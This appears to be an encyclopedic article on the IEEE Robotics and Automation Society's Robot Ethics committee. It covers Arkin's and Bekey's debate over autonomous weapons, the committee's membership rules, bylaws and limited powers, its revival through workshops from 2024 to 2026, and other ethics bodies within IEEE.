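The people around the committee disagreed about military robots more than about any other subject. Arkin told Ubois that he saw an "almost inevitable march toward autonomous systems in the battlefield", and that the real responsibility was therefore to build in safeguards so that armies use the technology as its makers intended. He did not object to killing within the ordinary rules of war, and he proposed writing those rules into a robot's control system as constraints on when it may fire.

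The helicopter video supports the second part of the argument, which is that human soldiers sometimes break the laws of war, so a machine could be an improvement without being perfect. By 2015, Arkin was arguing that such robots could reduce civilian casualties and that it was too early to call for a ban, according to the list of publications in his curriculum vitae.

Arkin also thought refusing to take part would achieve little. His example was Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who turned down military money and attacked colleagues who accepted it. Arkin admired Wiener's stand but thought the defence industry had overridden him and his field had suffered for it. He preferred to "put a rudder into the ship". He was happy to take the Department of Defense's money, especially with his country at war, provided he could publish the results. He also respected Ben Kuipers, a Quaker roboticist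 who had refused military funding throughout his career.

The weak point in Arkin's argument is the word "inevitable". The World (2013), an American radio programme with Arkin as a guest, asked whether people want robot soldiers at all, and his argument mostly leaves that question unanswered. Arkin himself told HistoryNet that new protocols might one day restrict or even forbid autonomous systems in battle, as has happened with lasers that blind. If states can forbid these weapons, their arrival depends partly on what roboticists agree to build. Wiener's failure also doesn't answer Kuipers, who refused the money because of his religion, not to change policy.

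The video is also an awkward example because, by Arkin's account, a superior officer gave the command that troubled him. A robot would have done better only if its designers had let it refuse an order, and armies may be slower to accept a robot that can refuse orders than one that aims well.

Arkin told HistoryNet that colleagues challenged him more in Europe and Japan than in the United States, where most robotics researchers had defence funding and could easily justify the work. At any time, two of the three co-chairs came from Europe or Japan. Veruggio, a critic of "intelligent" weapons, served with Arkin for up to four years. No record of an argument between them survives, and the committee took no known position on autonomous weapons.

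Eighteen years after the interview with Ubois, Arkin was still working towards the reliability that his case depends on. At the committee's Los Angeles workshop in August 2025, he gave a talk called "Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems". In April 2026 he and his colleagues presented a way to measure how hard an ethical decision is for such a weapon, as a basis for testing it.

### Bekey's discomfort with military funding

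Bekey's experience with military technology went back further than Arkin's. Soon after his graduate studies, he worked at a Los Angeles aerospace company on a computer simulation of an intercontinental ballistic missile in flight. In the 1990s, the Defense Department gave his university laboratory several large contracts and grants for robotics. Bekey was pleased that the money supported his doctoral students, but he became "increasingly uncomfortable with work on military robots" and was disturbed by how people were using them.

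Bekey called himself patriotic, said that his complaint was not a direct criticism of the US military, and accepted that countries need a defence because they have not learned to settle every dispute peacefully. He did not give up military funding. The Office of Naval Research, which also sponsored Arkin, funded Bekey's well-known report with Lin and Abney on the risks and ethics of military robots. Bekey and Arkin had edited a book together in 1997. They differed in how they felt about the work and how difficult they expected it to be, but neither thought that roboticists should boycott the military.

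For Bekey, the important distinction was whether a person or the machine decides to fire. He considered a Predator drone a robot when it takes off, navigates and lands by itself, but not when it releases a missile on a person's command. If the drone makes that decision itself, it is a robot in that respect too.

He then imagined a robot programmed to follow the rules of war and avoid civilian casualties as far as possible. An officer orders it to destroy a house where dangerous enemy soldiers are hiding, but its sensors detect many children through the walls. Bekey expected that the computers of 2010 would lock up and the robot would freeze.

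Arkin could accept part of this. A robot that freezes outside the house has not killed the children, and its designers could make holding fire the standard response whenever an order conflicts with a constraint. That would settle the easy version of the case, but not one in which the soldiers in the house were about to attack a school. Holding fire would then lead to deaths too, and the robot would have to weigh one group of children against another using only its sensor data.

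Bekey did think that robots could acquire a working morality, and that people would come to expect it of them. But he expected designers to add most ethical safeguards only after robots had done harm. He recalled that factories put fences around industrial robots only after one in Japan had malfunctioned and killed a worker. This is a stronger objection to Arkin's programme than the frozen robot, because an army that learned this way would be learning from the deaths of the civilians Arkin wanted to protect.

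## Membership, powers and standing within the society

Anyone can join the committee for free. According to the IEEE RAS joining page, newcomers need a free IEEE account but not an IEEE membership. After logging in, they find the committee in IEEE's membership catalogue (which RAS calls a "maze"), add it to a shopping cart, confirm some contact details and check out for $0. New members then receive messages about the committee's activities.

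Membership is little more than a subscription to a mailing list, because joining requires no test of expertise and no vote by existing members. A nurse or a lawyer can join on the same terms as a roboticist, which suits a committee whose founders wanted engineers to talk to people from other fields.

### How many members are there?

No list or count of the committee's members has been found. The committee's joining page on the society's website defines robot ethics and links to instructions for joining, but does not identify anyone who has joined.

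Other committees publish more about their members. IEEE RAS has a list of nearly 170 names for the Cognitive Robotics committee, which AdCom approved in 2014. Most entries give an employer and a joining date, the latest in December 2024. Most members work at universities, and some at companies such as Nvidia, Fanuc and Bosch. Matthias Scheutz, the former co-chair of the ethics committee, is a founding member. With a similar list for the ethics committee, one could check whether philosophers are as rare among its members as among its co-chairs.

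The Telerobotics committee, which covers remotely controlled robots, dates its membership figures to 17 October 2025. Its members had to register again because the society was moving its committees into IEEE's own system to "re-energize" them and improve data privacy (IEEE RAS, 2025). If the ethics committee went through the same change, people who joined years ago may no longer be members. RAS probably has an exact membership count for the ethics committee, since everyone now joins through the same catalogue.

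### The April 2024 bylaws, step by step

The *IEEE Robotics and Automation Society Bylaws*, dated 30 April 2024, are the fullest available statement of the rules. AdCom revised them in March 2025, so some details may have changed.

The Technical Activities Board establishes each technical committee, and AdCom then approves it. The approval can be a formality. According to IEEE RAS's *RAS Virtual AdCom Meeting* (2025), AdCom approved two new technical committees in March 2025 as part of a consent agenda, a group of motions that members pass together without debating each one.

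The society's vice president for technical activities proposes the chairs and the president approves them. The committee's members do not elect the chairs but may have a chance to volunteer. In March 2026, Hugo Rodrigue, who was then vice president for technical activities, invited people in the society to nominate themselves or others as co-chairs of three committees that still had vacancies. In *2nd Call for Nominations*, he asked candidates for a statement of purpose and left the choice to the committees' leaders and the board.

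A chair may serve at most two consecutive three-year terms and becomes eligible again after three years away. Up to two co-chairs can stay for an extra year to ease the transition. If Jim Torresen's first term began when he restarted the ethics committee in 2024, he will have to step down by about 2030. If his three fellow co-chairs started at the same time, they will reach the limit then too, and only two of the four could stay for the extra year. This turnover is a real risk because the committee has already had one long gap.

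While in office, the chairs sit on the Technical Activities Board, which must meet at least twice a year. The board also includes the chairs of more than 40 other technical committees, the society's president, the editors of its journals and several other officers, so one committee has little influence there.

Every year, the vice president reports to AdCom on the technical committees and must recommend whether each one should continue or dissolve. The ethics committee continued through several quiet years, so either this requirement was introduced after them or the officers applied it leniently. The bylaws had no process for retiring technical committees until AdCom added one in March 2025, which suggests that closing a committee had been awkward before then. Two months later, the Technical Activities Board reported that it was reviewing committees every three years and had gone over the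 retirement procedure, according to IEEE RAS's *RAS AdCom Meeting* (2025). No published review of the ethics committee has been found.

These rules cannot be assumed to have applied in 2004. Rodrigue traces the current three-year terms to bylaws that took effect in August 2022. Ronald Arkin's roughly five years as co-chair would have fitted within a six-year limit, but there is no evidence that the limit existed then.

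### What the committee has no power to do

The committee has no vote in AdCom, the society's governing body, so it has to persuade those who do. AdCom has 24 voting members: 18 elected by the society's members, the president, the previous and next presidents, the secretary, the treasurer and the chair of the student committee. The vice president for technical activities, who represents the technical committees, attends without a vote.

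The committee also cannot set standards. That work belongs to the Standing Committee for Standards Activities, which reports to the society's Industrial Activities Board and tries to "formally adopt and confirm best practices" as standards. It follows its own rulebook, IEEE RAS's *Policies and Procedures for Standards Development* (2023), because an IEEE standards committee must manage how a standard originates and changes. If the ethics committee wrote a procedure for testing whether a home robot protects its user's privacy, it would have to persuade the standards committee to take up the procedure.

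The bylaws also give technical committees no authority to discipline anyone. The roboethics committee cannot investigate a member who builds an objectionable robot, reject a conference paper or require authors to add an ethics statement.

A technical committee may sponsor working groups, which are smaller groups of members with a shared technical interest. AdCom has to approve each group, which can then hold workshops and ask the society's journals for special issues, provided the relevant boards agree. A working group on care robots, for example, could work for two years on questions that a workshop has to cover in an afternoon. The ethics committee appears not to have sponsored any working groups, as no record of one has turned up.

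Nothing in the bylaws prevents a technical committee from publishing a voluntary checklist for researchers, so the committee's lack of authority is a poor explanation for why the "shared tools" in its original mission are missing.

### One committee among more than 40

A presentation by IEEE RAS, posted in December 2025, lists 44 technical committees, including Robot Ethics. By June 2026, the society's web page *Technical Committees* gave the number as 47. RAS may have added three committees, or the slides may have been out of date when RAS posted them. The slides were certainly prepared carelessly, since they give the society more than five million members, when its president had reported just over 20,000 in March 2025.

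Robot Ethics is the only one of the society's 44 technical committees with ethics in its name. A few others cover related subjects, such as the committees on the verification of autonomous systems and on energy, environment and safety. Most of the rest cover a kind of robot or a technique.

RAS groups its committees into five clusters that meet regularly so that committees with related interests can work together. IEEE RAS's *Technical Committee Clusters*, from April 2024, puts Robot Ethics in the Robotics Foundation Cluster, alongside 15 committees on subjects such as computer vision, motion planning and soft robots. The committees on human-robot interaction, rehabilitation and humanoids are in a different cluster, although most of the Robot Ethics committee's recent work is about robots that live with people. A committee that wants to discuss care robots would find more to talk about with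 the people who build them, though one could defend the current placement because ethical questions concern every kind of robot.

The December 2025 presentation has a separate set of eight clusters, which the Industrial Activities Board devised to help companies find the right committee. Robot Ethics is in the "TeleOperation & Interaction" cluster with human-robot interaction, humanoids and wearable robots, which seems the better fit. Neither grouping affects the committee's powers, and the April 2024 bylaws do not mention clusters.

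Technical committees can also apply for a rank that brings more support and visibility. The Gold Ribbon is for well-established communities with a related conference or journal that is at least half owned by the society. The ethics committee has no such conference or journal, so it is unlikely to qualify. The Blue Ribbon, which the Technical Activities Board announced in December 2023, is for growing and active committees without such a conference or journal, and the ethics committee could plausibly apply for it now. There is no sign that it holds either ribbon. IEEE RAS's *IEEE Robotics and Automation Society Policies and Procedures Manual* (2024) also lists a Most Active Technical Committee Award, but no record was found of the ethics committee winning it.

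### Is the committee still active?

In September 2025, IEEE RAS's web page for the committee still described 2004 as "almost a decade ago", and a visitor could easily have concluded that the committee was defunct.

Between 2021 and March 2026, the IEEE RAS news feed for technical committees carried nothing from Robot Ethics, while the committee on micro- and nanorobots announced seven webinars there from 2023 onwards. But only six committees posted anything under their own names, so the feed is weak evidence of how active the others were.

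The events of 2024 to 2026 are better evidence, and they show that the committee is active again. After the workshops of May 2024 and August 2025, a second full-day workshop in the 2024 series took place at ICRA in Vienna on 1 June 2026. ICRA's *Workshops & Tutorials* lists it in the official programme, and Robohub's *Reflections from ICRA 2026* (2026) describes attending it at the start of the conference week.

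The call for papers for the ICRA workshop in Vienna does not name the committee as organiser, but its opening paragraphs match those of the committee's own Los Angeles workshop almost word for word. Torresen and Edson Prestes also helped organise the first workshop in the series. It is therefore reasonable to count the Vienna workshop as effectively the committee's work.

The Vienna organisers planned a book as well as a day's discussion. Authors could submit anything from a two-page abstract to a six-page paper, and the organisers planned to invite those with accepted papers of at least four pages to write longer versions for the book, with Springer as publisher. The topics included emotion classification, remote monitoring and the storage of sensitive data, as well as ethics and law, so an engineer who builds smart-home sensors could submit a paper without a background in moral philosophy.

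The committee is also trying to grow. In the announcement for Los Angeles, IEEE RAS said it hoped to recruit "relevant and active new members", and the organisers told participants they needed no background in ethics or law. In March 2026, Rodrigue was still seeking co-chairs for three other committees, so this one either had no vacancies or had already filled them.

The revival seems to depend heavily on Torresen. The page for the 2024 workshop, *Workshop-WOROBET-ICRA2024* (University of Oslo, 2023), is on his university's website and lists March 2023 as its first publication date. Unless the university reused an older page, planning began before the committee restarted, and the committee may have been revived because of a workshop that would have happened anyway. Volunteer groups often restart this way, but they can also stop again when one person gets busy.

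Some of the ethics sessions at the society's conferences come from outside the committee. ICRA 2025 in Atlanta had an ethics forum on robots as surveillance tools and on their effects on labour. ICRA's *Robot Ethics Forum* describes a plan to bring in experts from several fields to discuss the history of both problems and what technologists could do about them. No link between the forum and the committee has turned up.

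### Other ethics bodies in RAS

Several other bodies in RAS have duties that an outsider might expect the Robot Ethics committee to have:

| Body | Reports to | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Research and Innovation Committee | The president, with a presentation to AdCom at least once a year | Monitors misuse of robotics and proposes action to AdCom |
| Standing Committee for Standards Activities | Industrial Activities Board | Turns best practices into standards |
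| Committee to Aid Reporting on Misconduct Concerns | Not stated in the bylaws | Listens to and supports people with concerns about harassment, discrimination or bullying at the society's events |
| Publication Ethics Committee | The vice presidents for publications and conferences | Makes recommendations about plagiarism |

The Responsible Research and Innovation Committee overlaps most with Robot Ethics. It grew out of the Human Rights and Ethics Committee, which had little to do with the ethics of robots. Under the April 2024 bylaws, the earlier committee recommended what AdCom should do for members or colleagues whose work a government or other authority had "severely hampered". For example, if a state barred a roboticist from travelling to conferences, the committee could suggest that the society protest. It also advised on matters such as conflicts of interest and relations between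 students and teachers.

In March 2025, Ludovic Righetti, then the society's vice president for media services, told AdCom that this committee was dormant and that IEEE already covered the workplace problems it dealt with. He proposed a new name and purpose, based on the society's mission to benefit humanity. Some people in the discussion said the committee should educate the community rather than judge it. AdCom passed the change on 24 May 2025 in Atlanta, and by June 2026 Righetti was the committee's chair, according to IEEE RAS's *Responsible Research and Innovation in Robotics and Automation Committee*.

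The new committee monitors "potential dual-use or misuse" of robotics. Dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications. The Robot Ethics committee's original scope, set two decades earlier, included the very similar "unintended warfare uses", but AdCom assigned the monitoring to the new committee.

If a company mounted a gun on a walking robot that used balance software published by a university laboratory, the Robot Ethics committee could hold a session about the case and invite the laboratory. Righetti's committee could propose that AdCom change its advice to researchers or campaign for a new law, since its mandate ranges from research practice to "policy advocacy". The proposal would go directly to AdCom, which could still refuse it.

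The Robot Ethics committee does not appear in the minutes of the two meetings, although in March AdCom discussed how the new body would relate to the Science and Technology Watch Board, which follows advances in robotics. If AdCom had regarded Robot Ethics as its main source of advice on ethics, the committee would probably appear in the record. Still, minutes leave out a great deal, and someone may have raised the new body's overlap with Robot Ethics too.

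RAS also previously had a Robotics and Automation Research and Practice Ethics Committee. In February 2023, AdCom voted to remove it from the bylaws and planned to turn it into a "Technical Community", according to IEEE RAS's *RAS AdCom Approves New Bylaws Changes* (2023). Its work may have passed to Robot Ethics, since RAS now treats its technical committees as technical communities in IEEE's catalogue, but no document confirms this.

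### Ethics elsewhere in IEEE

The IEEE Standards Association, which develops and publishes IEEE's standards, started its own initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems in 2016. The initiative's chair was Raja Chatila, a French roboticist whose research includes ethics and who had been president of RAS in 2014 and 2015, according to a biography from ENSTA Paris. Unlike a technical committee inside one society, the initiative could draw on people from across IEEE and beyond, and its ideas had a much shorter route to becoming standards.

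Chatila knew the society's committees well and was a founding member of the one on cognitive robotics, but he is not on any known roster of Robot Ethics co-chairs. His choice of the Standards Association makes sense for someone who wanted to change what manufacturers do, because a company can write a standard into a contract.

IEEE's Society on Social Implications of Technology (SSIT) also has a technical committee on ethics. According to IEEE SSIT's *Ethics/Human Values*, the committee aims to encourage engineers to reflect on their professional responsibilities and act on them. It covers all of engineering, so a civil engineer would have as much reason to join as a roboticist. Like the Robot Ethics committee, it relies on persuasion, but Robot Ethics has the advantage of belonging to the society that runs ICRA.
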